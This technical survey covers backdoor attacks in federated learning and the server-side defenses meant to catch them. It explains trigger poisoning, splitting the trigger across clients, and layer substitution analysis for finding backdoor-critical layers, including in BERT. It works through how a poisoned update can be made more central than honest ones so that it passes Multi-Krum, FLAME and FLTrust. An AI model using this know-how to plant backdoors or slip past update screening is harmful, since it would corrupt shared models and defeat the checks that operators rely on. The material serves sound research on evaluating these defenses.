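# Federated backdoors confined to a few layers or coordinates, and how to test defenses against them

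## Federated training, backdoors and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones or hospitals. A central server holds the shared model. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changed model, and the server averages these models. Because the server never sees the data, it cannot directly check whether a client trained honestly. A malicious client can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that makes the model give an output of the attacker's choosing whenever a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, appears in the input. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

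A server can defend itself by comparing the clients' updates and discarding or shrinking the ones that stand out. To avoid standing out, some attackers leave most of the model roughly as an honest client would and put the backdoor into a few layers, or into scattered parameters that honest clients rarely change.

### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. At the start of each training round, the server picks some clients at random, often 10 out of 100 in experiments, and sends them the current global model. Each client makes a few passes over its own examples, adjusting the parameters after each batch to reduce the model's error, and sends the updated model back. The server averages the returned models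 to produce the global model for the next round.

A client's update is the difference between the model it trained and the global model it received. Averaging the models comes to the same thing as adding the average update to the old model, and security papers usually write the step that way. For n clients with updates Δ₁ to Δₙ:

new global model = old global model + (η / n) × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

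Here η is a server learning rate that scales the whole step, and η = 1 gives plain averaging. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by the number of examples it holds. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, uses equal weights because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by claiming to hold a huge dataset.

### Layers and coordinates

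An update is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model. A coordinate is a parameter or its entry in the update. If a client receives a parameter at 0.120 and returns it at 0.135, the update holds 0.015 at that coordinate. Coordinates are grouped into named layers. The table below breaks down a small image classifier from *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The classifier is trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28×28 grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The counts assume convolutions without padding.

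| Layer | Shape | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| conv1.weight | 32 filters of 3×3×1 | 288 |
| conv1.bias | 32 | 32 |
| conv2.weight | 64 filters of 3×3×32 | 18,432 |
| conv2.bias | 64 | 64 |
| fc1.weight | 128 × 9,216 | 1,179,648 |
| fc1.bias | 128 | 128 |
| fc2.weight | 10 × 128 | 1,280 |
| fc2.bias | 10 | 10 |
| Whole update | | 1,199,882 |

Zhuang and colleagues call this a five-layer network. Many papers count weights and biases as separate layers, which would give it eight, so a statement like "the attack touches three layers" is ambiguous unless the counting method is given.

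One of the eight layers, fc1.weight, holds 98% of all coordinates, so an attack confined to that layer can still change more than a million of them. An attack that changes only 1% of the coordinates may still touch all eight layers. A defense against attacks confined to a few layers therefore may not help against attacks confined to a few coordinates, or vice versa.

### The square trigger and its pieces

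*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the basic backdoor in a different setting, where a customer pays an outside party to train a model. That party adds training images with a trigger and a wrong label. In the paper's street-sign example, the trigger could be a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. The backdoored network classified the marked sign as a speed limit sign, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. The model passes the customer's validation because the validation images contain no Post-it notes.

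In the federated version, the attacker needs to control only a client. Zhuang and colleagues stamp a 5×5 pixel square into the bottom right corner of half the malicious client's training images and relabel those images as class 5, which is "dog" in CIFAR-10 (32×32 color photographs in ten classes) and "sandal" in Fashion-MNIST. The local model learns both its normal task and the backdoor from this mixture, and the client's update carries both to the server. Papers call this the BadNets attack, or simply the baseline.

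Averaging dilutes a malicious client's update, since one client among ten supplies a tenth of the step, but repetition can make up for that. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments with no defense and one malicious client in every round, the square trigger worked about 71% of the time on ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, with CIFAR-10, and nearly always on a small network with Fashion-MNIST.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced model replacement, a faster method in which the malicious client multiplies its update so that the backdoor survives averaging at full strength. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy, while ordinary data poisoning needed 400. The multiplied update is far larger than any other client's, and Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) observe in *DBA* that a server can easily detect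 it from its magnitude.

The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), introduced by Xie and colleagues, cuts the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece. Zhuang and colleagues cut the 5×5 square into rectangles of 2×2, 2×3, 3×2 and 3×3 pixels. No client trains on the whole square, but the attacker uses it against the finished model. Xie and colleagues reported that DBA was stronger and lasted longer than an attack by a single client with the full trigger. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, DBA still succeeded 89% of the time 50 rounds after the attack, compared with 21% for the single attacker.

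Those claims have not held up well. In their repeated-attack experiments, Xie and colleagues made every attacker take part in every round. When Dao and colleagues sampled clients at random instead, DBA reached 38% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% for the complete square. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, found that the original comparison set four attackers with pieces of the trigger against one attacker with the full trigger, so it changed both the split and the number of attackers. They reran DBA's scaled attack against four attackers who all used the full trigger, and the full trigger beat the split version in every repetition. A single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 percentage points of those four. Splitting did help when the pieces sat in the four corners of the image, but DBA papers don't normally use that layout.

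DBA remains a standard baseline, but Zhuang and colleagues test it with one malicious client per round, so the pieces of its trigger never arrive together. That probably explains why DBA does so badly there even with no defense (11% on ResNet-18, against 71% for the plain square). Beating DBA is easy under those conditions, so the plain square is the better comparison.

### What the attacker controls and what the server sees

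The papers mostly agree on what the attacker can do and see. The attacker controls a minority of the clients. Zhuang and colleagues cap this share at 50%, because existing defenses can hardly cope with more, and make 10% of clients malicious by default. The attacker controls the data and training procedure on those clients and the weights they send back, and the clients may coordinate. Like every participant, the attacker sees the global model each round. It does not see honest clients' data, and it cannot alter their training or the server's averaging rule.

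Researchers agree less about what the attacker knows of the defense. Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the aggregation rule. In Zhuang and colleagues' setup, the attacker assumes a strict rule and tests its attack against that rule, using models trained on the malicious clients' own clean data in place of the honest clients' models.

Assuming that 10% of participants are malicious is generous to the attacker in a network of a million phones, where it means 100,000 phones, but less so in a consortium of ten hospitals, where it means one. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* argues that nobody can ensure that every participant is honest when there are millions of them, which seems right, but it also reports that fewer than 1% of participants can maintain a backdoor.

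Dao and colleagues assume a trustworthy server that can read each client's update but has no clean data for testing. Some defenses need clean data. FLTrust compares clients' updates with one that the server computes on a small clean dataset, and Zhuang and colleagues gave it 300 examples for this. Some deployments use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update to the server. This protects clients' privacy but, as Lian and colleagues point out, also removes the signal that most server-side filters use. A defense that inspects individual updates, whether whole or layer by layer, will not run in such a system unless someone builds the inspection into the protocol.

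### Why honest updates differ

Even without an attacker, the updates in a round differ. Client data would be IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client held a random sample of the whole dataset, but real clients hold non-IID data. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs trucks.

McMahan and colleagues tested an extreme version by sorting MNIST by digit and dividing it so that most clients had only two digits. Training on a client with only 3s and 8s lowers the model's score for 5, while training on a client with 5s and 6s raises it. Both clients are honest, but their updates can point in opposite directions on the coordinates that produce this score. The disagreement also slows training. In one configuration, a convolutional network needed 18 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 173 rounds on the two-digit split.

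The security papers use milder splits. Zhuang and colleagues assign each image to the client group that matches its class with probability q = 0.5, and otherwise to one of the other nine groups, so roughly half of a client's images belong to a single class. Dao and colleagues draw the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares, with parameter α = 0.5, as do Lian and colleagues. Lowering α increases the skew, while lowering q reduces it, down to q = 0.1. The value 0.5 therefore means different things in the two schemes, so results on "non-IID data" from different papers are not exactly comparable.

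The basic difficulty for a defense is choosing how strictly to filter client updates. A threshold tight enough to exclude every unusual update also excludes honest clients with unusual data, while a looser one can let an attacker's updates through.

### Four measures

Backdoor success rate, also called attack success rate or backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output. Main-task accuracy is the global model's accuracy on clean test data. The malicious acceptance rate is the share of malicious updates that a defense lets into the average, and the benign acceptance rate is the share of honest updates that it lets in.

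For example, a test set might contain 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes, with class 5 as the backdoor's target. If the global model labels 8,000 clean images correctly, its main-task accuracy is 80%. To measure the backdoor, the tester excludes the 1,000 images that really are class 5, as Xie and colleagues and Lian and colleagues do, because labeling them correctly would count as a backdoor success. The tester stamps the square on the other 9,000. If the model labels 8,100 of them class 5, the backdoor success rate is 90%.

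Suppose training ran for 200 rounds, each with nine honest clients and one malicious client. The server used Multi-Krum, a defense that keeps the updates closest to their neighbors, and kept four of the ten updates in each round. If it kept the malicious update in 20 rounds, the malicious acceptance rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The server kept 800 updates in total, so 780 were honest. Honest clients submitted 1,800 updates, which makes the benign acceptance rate 780 out of 1,800, or about 43%.

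Zhuang and colleagues measured nearly the same rates for the plain square trigger on VGG19, a larger image network, with non-IID data: 10.1% of malicious updates and 43.3% of benign ones were accepted. The benign rate is low because the filter keeps only four of ten updates, not because it mistakes honest clients for attackers. With nine honest clients and one attacker, it can accept at most four of the nine honest updates (44%), or three (33%) if it also accepts the attacker's. Benign acceptance rates are therefore hard to compare between defenses that keep different numbers of updates.

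The malicious acceptance rate is useful only for defenses that filter updates. A defense that shrinks every update and adds noise accepts all of them by design, so its rate is always 100%, whether or not the backdoor succeeds. When Lian and colleagues ran such a defense against four attackers with the full trigger, the backdoor success rate was 71% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on MNIST. Some papers report recall, the share of malicious updates that the defense caught. For a filter, the malicious acceptance rate is 100% minus recall.

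Success rates also depend on when they are measured. For the plain square trigger on VGG19 against FLAME, a defense that clusters updates and discards the outliers, Zhuang and colleagues report a best success rate of 47% and an average of 8% on non-IID data. Reporting only the best value would make the attack look much more effective than reporting only the average.

The acceptance rates show how much non-IID data helps poisoned updates get past the defenses. On VGG19, Multi-Krum accepted 10.1% of the plain square's updates with non-IID data and 0.5% with IID data, while FLAME accepted 16.6% and none. The gap was smaller on ResNet-18 and almost absent on the small network. Both defenses rejected more than four out of five of these poisoned updates in every setting.

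Both defenses measure how far each client's full update lies from the others, and a client that trains its entire network on poisoned images changes its update enough for them to detect. Can a change too small to stand out in the full update still plant a backdoor, and can checks on single layers or coordinates find it?

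## How whole-update checks work and why a small change can pass

A whole-update check reduces a client's update to one distance, norm, similarity or cluster label. The check needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it combines contributions from every layer, so ordinary deviations in the other layers can hide a large deviation in one. How easily this happens depends on what the check computes.

### Norm clipping

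The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Norm clipping shrinks any update Δ that is longer than a bound S and leaves shorter ones alone:

clipped update = Δ × min(1, S / ‖Δ‖)

Norm clipping weakens model replacement, because multiplying an update by 100 achieves little if the server scales it back down. It does not affect an attacker who stays under the bound, however the norm is distributed across layers, so an attacker could put the whole allowance into one layer.

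The bound S is hard to choose. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) point out in *FLAME* that a high bound lets an attacker scale a malicious update up to it, while a low one shrinks honest updates and hurts performance on the main task. They also found that honest updates get shorter as training goes on, so a fixed bound that suits the early rounds is too loose later.

### Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed Krum for distributed training in which some machines are "Byzantine", meaning that they may send anything at all. The server assumes that at most f of the n updates are malicious and gives each update a score:

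score of update i = sum of ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates j nearest to it

Krum takes the lowest-scoring update as the whole step for that round. The sum leaves out distant updates to guard against collusion. If it included every update, several colluding clients could send extreme updates that drag the average far away, and one more could submit that average and be selected.

Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum. Blanchard and colleagues select one update, remove it and repeat. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyzes a simpler variant that computes the scores once and averages the q updates with the lowest scores. Versions also differ in how many neighbors each score covers. With ten clients and f = 2, the original score covers six neighbors, the 2022 variant covers seven,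 and the version that Zhuang and colleagues describe covers eight.

Krum's proof holds only under strict conditions. Honest updates must be independent draws from one distribution, which non-IID data violates, and their typical distance from their mean must be small compared with the length of that mean. For ten clients and f = 2, the formula in Blanchard and colleagues requires a ratio below one-sixth, which means a cosine above about 0.97 between any two honest updates. (Cosine measures agreement in direction, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular to −1 for opposite.) The proof also concerns only whether training makes progress on the main task, which it can do even when the model is backdoored.

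### FLAME

FLAME combines a filter with clipping and noise. In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, between every pair of clients.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as outliers. FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to just over half the clients, six out of ten, and discards every client outside that cluster.
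3. It clips the remaining updates to the median norm of all the updates, including the discarded ones.
4. It averages them and adds random Gaussian noise to the model, in proportion to the clipping bound.

Nguyen and colleagues expect the clustering to remove only the poisoned updates that deviate most, and the noise to eliminate the effect of the rest. They tested this on network traffic from household devices, with 80 malicious clients out of 200. Each malicious client poisoned a random 5% to 20% of its data, so that no clear gap separated attackers from honest clients. The clustering alone caught none of the attackers, and the backdoor worked every time. With clipping and noise added, the backdoor's success rate fell to zero.

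In another experiment on the same dataset, however, noise strong enough to remove the backdoor by itself cut main-task accuracy to 54%. After clustering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The supporting proof covers linear models, while the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments like these.

Nguyen and colleagues describe FLAME as comparing angles between updates, but their algorithm takes cosines of the full local models. Each local model is the same global model plus an update, and the global model is usually much longer than any update. The cosine distance between two local models is therefore roughly half their squared distance divided by the squared length of the global model. Scaling up an update changes this cosine distance, although Nguyen and colleagues give immunity to scaling as an advantage of using cosines. An implementation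 of FLAME that compares full models therefore behaves more like a distance check.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train on its clean dataset each round, as a client would, to get a reference update Δ₀. The server then computes a trust score for each client:

trust score = max(0, cosine of Δᵢ and Δ₀)

The server rescales every client's update to the length of Δ₀ and averages the results, weighted by their trust scores. Every update gets some weight unless it points away from the reference. Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues justify this by arguing that short updates more often come from honest clients, but a careful attacker can exploit that assumption.

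FLTrust, using fewer than 100 clean examples, withstood attacks designed against it even when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious. Those attacks tried to ruin the global model's accuracy by pushing the model backward. A backdoor attacker wants the main task to improve, so its update can agree with the server's update on most coordinates.

### DnC

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed DnC (divide-and-conquer), which removes spectral outliers, a technique that *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) had applied to training examples. They reported that DnC was 2.5 to 12 times more resilient than earlier defenses, and they too measured resilience by lost accuracy.

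The spectral step first subtracts the average update from each client's update. The server then uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction along which the results vary most, scores each update by how far it lies along that direction, and drops the updates with the highest scores. This works when the attackers cause much of the variation. If honest clients' updates differ more from each other than from the attacker's, the direction of greatest variation reflects differences in honest clients' data, and those with unusual data get the highest scores.

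### What happens to a plain backdoor

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*, Yang, Yan and colleagues tested four of these defenses against the plain square trigger on non-IID data, with one malicious client among ten in each round. All figures are percentages, and backdoor success is averaged over time.

| Defense | Backdoor success, VGG19 on CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Main-task accuracy, VGG19 |
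|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 97.9 | 81.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 6.0 | 3.6 | 74.2 |
| FLAME | 7.8 | 7.0 | 58.1 |
| FLTrust | 42.5 | 89.1 | 83.1 |
| DnC | 3.7 | 4.0 | 81.1 |

DnC looks best here because it stopped the backdoor without reducing accuracy. FLTrust barely slowed the backdoor on ResNet-18. FLAME lost 23 points of accuracy on VGG19, far more than the negligible loss Nguyen and colleagues reported, but they distributed the CIFAR-10 images randomly among clients, and on non-IID data FLAME's clustering also discards honest clients.

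In Yang and colleagues' setup, malicious clients made six passes over their data per round, while honest clients made two. The extra passes probably make the plain attack stronger when there is no defense but also easier to detect, so the low numbers are weak evidence of how more careful attackers would do.

### How the layers add up

Write a and b for two updates, and a_l and b_l for their parts in layer l. Squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so it is also a sum over layers:

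‖a − b‖² = Σ_l ‖a_l − b_l‖²

The contribution of a single layer depends on the two norms and on the cosine within that layer, cos_l:

‖a_l − b_l‖² = ‖a_l‖² + ‖b_l‖² − 2 ‖a_l‖ ‖b_l‖ cos_l

The cosine of the whole updates is a weighted sum of the layer cosines:

cos(a, b) = Σ_l (‖a_l‖ / ‖a‖) × (‖b_l‖ / ‖b‖) × cos_l

Each fraction is a layer's norm share, which is the layer's norm divided by the norm of the whole update. A layer with a small share in both updates has almost no effect on the total, whatever its own cosine is.

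In a hypothetical network with ten layers, every honest update has norm 1 in each layer, and any two honest updates have a cosine of 0.3 in each layer. Each layer's norm share is 1/√10. A layer's weight in the total cosine is the product of the two updates' shares, or 1/10, so the total cosine is 0.30. Each layer adds 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.4 to the squared distance between the two updates, for a total of 14.

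Now suppose an attacker reverses its cosine with honest clients in one layer, from 0.3 to −0.3, and keeps the norm at 1. The total cosine falls only to 0.27 − 0.03 = 0.24. That layer's contribution to the squared distance rises from 1.4 to 2.6, which raises the total from 14 to 15.2, or by about 9%. The change would be obvious in that layer alone, which is why Layer-wise Multi-Krum scores layers separately. The robust learning rate goes further and compares the signs of single coordinates.

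If the attacker also multiplies the reversed layer by five, it adds 25 + 1 + 3 = 29. The squared distance rises to 41.6, and the cosine drops to 1.2 / √340, or about 0.07. The attack still touches the same layer and the same number of parameters, but every check can now detect it.

Layer norms vary widely in real networks. Yang and colleagues plotted the norms of VGG19's layers during training on two scales, one running up to 5 and the other only to 0.4. Suppose one layer of the invented network has norm 0.1 in every update. Reversing that layer in one update moves the total cosine from 0.300 to 0.299. If the layer's norm is 5 in every update, the same reversal moves the cosine from 0.30 to −0.14, and FLTrust would give the update no weight.

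None of these formulas uses the number of changed parameters. A million coordinates that each move by 0.001 add as much squared distance as one coordinate that moves by 1. An attack on fc1.weight, which holds 98% of the parameters in the small Fashion-MNIST network, can therefore be harder to detect than an attack on a handful of biases. Readers can't judge the stealth of an attack that "changes only 1% of the model" unless they also know the size of the change.

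*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that returns one submitted update unchanged is resilient when corrupted values are counted separately at each coordinate. This applies to Krum, which selects a single update, but not directly to Multi-Krum, which averages several.

### How much room honest clients leave

Whether a squared distance of 15.2 exposes the attacker depends on how far apart the honest clients' updates are. If all nine were at a squared distance of 14 from each other, Multi-Krum with six neighbors would score each of them 84 and the attacker 91.2, so the attacker would rank last. But an honest client with unusual data, whose cosine with the others is 0.2, is at a squared distance of 16 from them and scores 96, which ranks it behind the attacker.

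But when Multi-Krum keeps four of ten updates, the attacker has to score lower than at least six of the nine honest clients, not just one or two. So besides making only a small change, the attacker has to bring the rest of its update closer to the middle of the updates than a typical honest update is.

In the example, an attacker can poison one layer and still be closer to each honest client than honest clients are to each other. Each honest layer has a part that all clients share, with squared length 0.3, and an individual part with squared length 0.7. Two honest clients differ by both of their individual parts, so their squared distance is 1.4 per layer, or 14 across all ten layers. The average of many honest updates has almost no individual part, so its squared distance from each client is only 0.7 per layer. If the attacker uses that average for nine layers and poisons the tenth, the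 squared distance from each honest client is 6.3 for the nine layers plus 2.6 for the poisoned one, or 8.9. The layer-wise poisoning attack does roughly this, using clean models from the attacker's own clients in place of the honest ones.

The table compares these updates. The last column assumes that FLTrust's reference update resembles one more honest client.

| Update | Cosine with an honest client | Squared distance to an honest client | Squared distance to the honest average | Weight under FLTrust |
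|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.30 | 14 | 7 | 10% |
| One layer reversed | 0.24 | 15.2 | 8.2 | 8% |
| One layer reversed and scaled by five | 0.07 | 41.6 | 34.6 | 2% |
| One layer reversed, the rest set to the honest average | 0.39 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 13% |

An update's distance from the honest average matters for DnC because it limits how far the update can lie from the center along any one direction. At a distance of 34.6, against 7 for honest clients, the scaled attack would dominate the variation and DnC would remove it. At 8.2, the attacker stands out only if honest clients all deviate by nearly the same amount, and at 1.9 it is less likely to be removed than any of them.

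Scaling up the layer also weakens the attack under FLTrust. After rescaling and weighting, the enlarged layer moves the global model by about 0.06 in the example's units, compared with about 0.08 for the plain reversed layer. The update in the last row gains from both steps, because FLTrust gives it more weight than an honest client's update and scales it up to full length.

*Fall of Empires* (2019) exploits the same weakness in Krum without targeting particular layers. The malicious clients all submit the same tiny update, pointing opposite to the honest average. In the ten-layer example, an update close to zero has a squared distance of about 10 to each honest update, so it too is more central than any of them, and the malicious copies are at distance zero from each other. The attack works when honest updates lie far enough apart, as they can under non-IID data, because Krum selects the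 most central update even if it is malicious.

These results depend on the assumed cosine of 0.3 between honest clients' updates. If the cosine were 0.95, the squared distance between two honest updates would be only 1, and reversing a single layer would add 3.8, raising it to 4.8. The same change is therefore easier to detect when honest clients' updates are similar.

### Penalizing distance over the whole model

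An attacker could also skip the layers entirely and train the whole model under a penalty for straying. Zhuang and colleagues tried this with a constraint-loss attack, adapted from an earlier attack called 3DFed. The malicious client minimizes

β × (error on the poisoned data) + (1 − β) × (distance from the global model)

so a smaller β means a tighter leash. They tested three values on ResNet-18 with IID CIFAR-10 data. The figures are percentages.

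| β | Backdoor success, no defense | Malicious acceptance, Multi-Krum | Backdoor success, Multi-Krum | Malicious acceptance, FLAME | Backdoor success, FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.7 | 0 | 3.2 | 66.2 | 94.1 |
| 0.01 | 83.4 | 0 | 3.2 | 78.3 | 28.2 |
| 0.001 | 3.8 | 0 | 3.1 | 84.5 | 3.8 |

Multi-Krum rejected all of these updates, even at the tightest setting, where the penalty destroyed the backdoor without any defense in place. In the same comparison, it accepted 94% of the updates from the layer-wise poisoning attack.

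FLAME did much worse. At β = 0.1, it accepted two-thirds of the malicious updates. On the same network and data, it accepted 73% of honest updates in the plain-square attack. The backdoor then worked 94% of the time at β = 0.1, so FLAME's noise did not remove what its clustering had missed. Zhuang and colleagues present the comparison as a reason to attack single layers. The results for Multi-Krum support that, but a crude penalty over the whole model was already enough against FLAME.

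Even the Multi-Krum result is narrower than it looks, because the penalty pulls the attacker's model toward the old global model, while Multi-Krum measures distance to the other clients' updates. An update near zero is more central than the honest ones only if the cosine between honest clients' updates is below 0.5. With IID data the cosine may well be higher, which would make a near-zero update an outlier. A penalty on the distance to an average clean update would have been a harder test.

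Earlier results point the other way. Nguyen and colleagues tested constrain-and-scale, an attack that also restrains the whole model during training. The backdoor's success rate stayed at 100% under Krum on all three of their datasets, while FLAME reduced it to zero. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different penalties and client populations, and Krum selects a single update each round where Multi-Krum averages several. But together they rule out any general claim that whole-model penalties fail against distance checks or succeed against FLAME.

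A uniform penalty restrains the layers that carry the backdoor as much as the layers that don't, and by β = 0.001 nothing useful was left. An attacker that can move the model only a small distance has to find out which layers the backdoor needs so that it can concentrate the change there.

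## Finding which layers carry a backdoor

Zhuang and colleagues find the layers that carry a backdoor by swapping layers between a clean and a poisoned copy of the same model, a procedure they call layer substitution analysis. A malicious client can run it with only its own data and the global model. Someone evaluating a defense can also run it, by planting their own trigger and checking which layers carry it.

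### Swapping layers between two copies

The client sets aside some of its images for validation and stamps the trigger on them. It then does the following:

1. It trains the global model on clean data until training converges, which gives the clean copy. It trains that copy further on poisoned data to get the poisoned copy.
2. It puts one clean layer into the poisoned copy, measures the backdoor success rate on the validation images, and puts the poisoned layer back. It repeats this for every layer and ranks the layers by how much success each swap cost.
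3. It goes back to the clean copy and adds poisoned layers in ranked order, keeping each one, until the backdoor works nearly as well as in the poisoned copy.

With B for the backdoor success rate, the score of layer l in step 2 is

drop(l) = B(poisoned copy) − B(poisoned copy with clean layer l)

Step 3 stops at the first set of layers L* for which

B(clean copy with poisoned layers L*) ≥ τ × B(poisoned copy)

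The layers in L* are the backdoor-critical layers. Zhuang and colleagues set the fraction τ to 0.95. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure with τ = 0.8.

The numbers below are invented. The backdoor works 96% of the time in the poisoned copy and 2% of the time in the clean copy, so with τ = 0.95 the target is 91.2%.

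| Layer, in ranked order | Success with this layer clean (%) | Drop (points) | Success after adding it to the clean copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fc1 | 30 | 66 | 41 |
| conv3 | 58 | 38 | 84 |
| conv2 | 90 | 6 | 93 |
| fc2 | 94 | 2 | not needed |
| conv1 | 95 | 1 | not needed |

The procedure stops after three layers. With τ = 0.8 the target would be 76.8%, and conv2 would not count as critical. Step 3 always reaches its target eventually, because copying every layer recreates the poisoned copy. The procedure therefore always finds a critical set, and only a small set is evidence that the backdoor is confined to a few layers.

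Zhuang and colleagues estimate the cost as

2n × t_backward + 2n(l + 1) × t_forward

for n examples and l layers, where t_forward is the time to run one example through the network and t_backward the time to compute its gradients. Training the two copies accounts for 2n(t_forward + t_backward), if each training run counts as one pass over the data, and the rest pays for at most 2l tests. ResNet-18 has 62 layers when weights and biases count separately, so the ranking takes 62 tests, and a critical set of ten layers takes ten more. Testing every combination would take 2⁶², or more than four quintillion.

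### Where the layers lie

In the five-layer Fashion-MNIST network, the only critical layer is fc1.weight. The backdoor fails when that layer is clean, even if every other layer is poisoned, and it works when only that layer is poisoned. But that layer contains almost all of the model's parameters, so larger networks provide better evidence of whether backdoors are concentrated in a few layers.

| Network and data | Backdoor | Critical layers |
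|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Fixed pattern, such as the square | About 9%, mostly deep, always including the final layer |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Dynamic trigger, produced by a generator network | 17 layers (41%) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Instagram-style filter over the whole image | 3 convolutions (7%), without the final layer |
| BERT and DistilBERT, movie-review sentiment | Text trigger | Attention weights near the output and linear layers in various blocks, without the final layer |

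Critical layers tend to be deep, which Zhuang and colleagues attribute to what image networks learn at each depth. Shallow layers respond to edges and textures, and deep layers combine these into objects. Zhuang and colleagues also found that bias layers were never critical.

The percentages for ResNet-18 fit a total of 41 weight layers rather than all 62 layers, since 17 layers are 41% of 41 but 27% of 62. The headline result is that at most 10 of 62 layers were critical across a range of training settings, but biases were never candidates in practice, and ten layers are 24% of the weight layers. For language models, Zhuang and colleagues report that critical layers made up less than a quarter of all layers but about half of the weight layers, which is not very concentrated.

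### What changes the answer

Moving the trigger to another part of the image left the critical layer of the small network unchanged. Changing its shape from a square to an apple or a watermark altered some of the critical layers in ResNet-18, but the final layer remained critical. The kind of trigger mattered much more, as the table shows. An evaluator who tests only the square could therefore miss some critical layers.

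The number of critical layers also depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, Zhuang and colleagues found four or five critical layers in ResNet-18, whether they trained for 20 epochs or 50. At 0.01, the number rose from seven to ten as training went on. An attacker who trains longer at a low learning rate may therefore spread the backdoor over twice as many layers.

They also report that the critical layers are likely to be the same when the network starts from different random weights. The evidence is unclear, because the caption of the figure they cite describes repeated runs from the same initialization.

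The critical layers can also change during federated training. Zhuang and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-18, reusing the layers identified in the first round. The backdoor success rate was 37.9%, compared with about 95% in their main experiment, where they repeated the analysis every round. But Foroughi and colleagues found that longer gaps between analyses made little difference under FLAME, because the critical layers stayed mostly the same. Both results could be true if the layers change little after the first rounds. It's safer to run the analysis on the current global model than on a fresh one.

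### Layers that act together

Step 2 works when every layer in a group is necessary, because removing any one of them breaks the backdoor, but it works poorly when layers can substitute for each other. If two layers can each carry the backdoor well enough alone, replacing either one with its clean version changes nothing, so both get a drop of zero and rank alongside layers that do nothing. Step 3 may then add several useless layers before it reaches one of these two, and it never removes the useless ones.

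Real networks seem to have some of this redundancy. When Zhuang and colleagues randomly left out 60% of the critical layers, their attack still had a high success rate. They also tested the attack against FLAME, poisoning an equal number of layers classified as non-critical. On VGG19 the backdoor worked 3% of the time, compared with 84% for the critical layers. On ResNet-18 it worked 46% of the time, compared with 90%. The critical layers were more effective in both networks, but in ResNet-18 the others could carry much of the backdoor too.

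Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *POLAR* that ranking layers one at a time ignores dependencies between them, and report that the selected layers fluctuate from round to round. They tried every pair of layers in ResNet-18 under two defenses. The pairs reached average success rates of 87% to 95%, compared with 66% to 89% for layers chosen by substitution. Some of that gain may come from getting past the defenses more often rather than from finding layers that carry the backdoor better, but the result suggests that the ranking does not find the smallest useful set.

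A transplanted layer may also fail because it was trained on the outputs of different earlier layers. Foroughi and colleagues therefore freeze the clean layers and briefly retrain the transplanted ones. They also train their poisoned copy directly from the global model, whereas Zhuang and colleagues start from the clean copy. Starting from the clean copy seems better for a diagnostic, because the two copies then differ only by the poisoned training.

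### Memorized labels are more spread out

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about a related kind of learning, the memorization of wrong labels. They gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label and trained image networks until the networks reproduced those labels too. They then replaced one layer at a time with its version from earlier in training, much as step 2 replaces a poisoned layer with a clean one. Replacing the final layers had little effect on the memorized labels. The layers that did matter varied between networks and also mattered for correctly labeled images.

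In a stricter test, they reset a single layer to its initial random weights and retrained it on only the correctly labeled images, with the rest of the network frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled images their wrong labels, even though the layer had been retrained without them, so the other layers must already have held the information. Memorization was quite concentrated at the level of individual neurons. Switching off about five neurons on average changed the network's answer for a mislabeled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labeled one, but those neurons were scattered across many layers.

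Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because linking a trigger to one class requires smaller changes than learning many difficult examples. This seems plausible because a backdoor is one rule that covers every triggered image, while mislabeling 10% of CIFAR-10's training set creates 5,000 unrelated exceptions. Each exception could depend on a few neurons in one or two layers, with the full set still spread through the network. The training also differed, since Zhuang and colleagues poisoned a model that already worked, while Maini and colleagues trained theirs from scratch with the wrong labels included.

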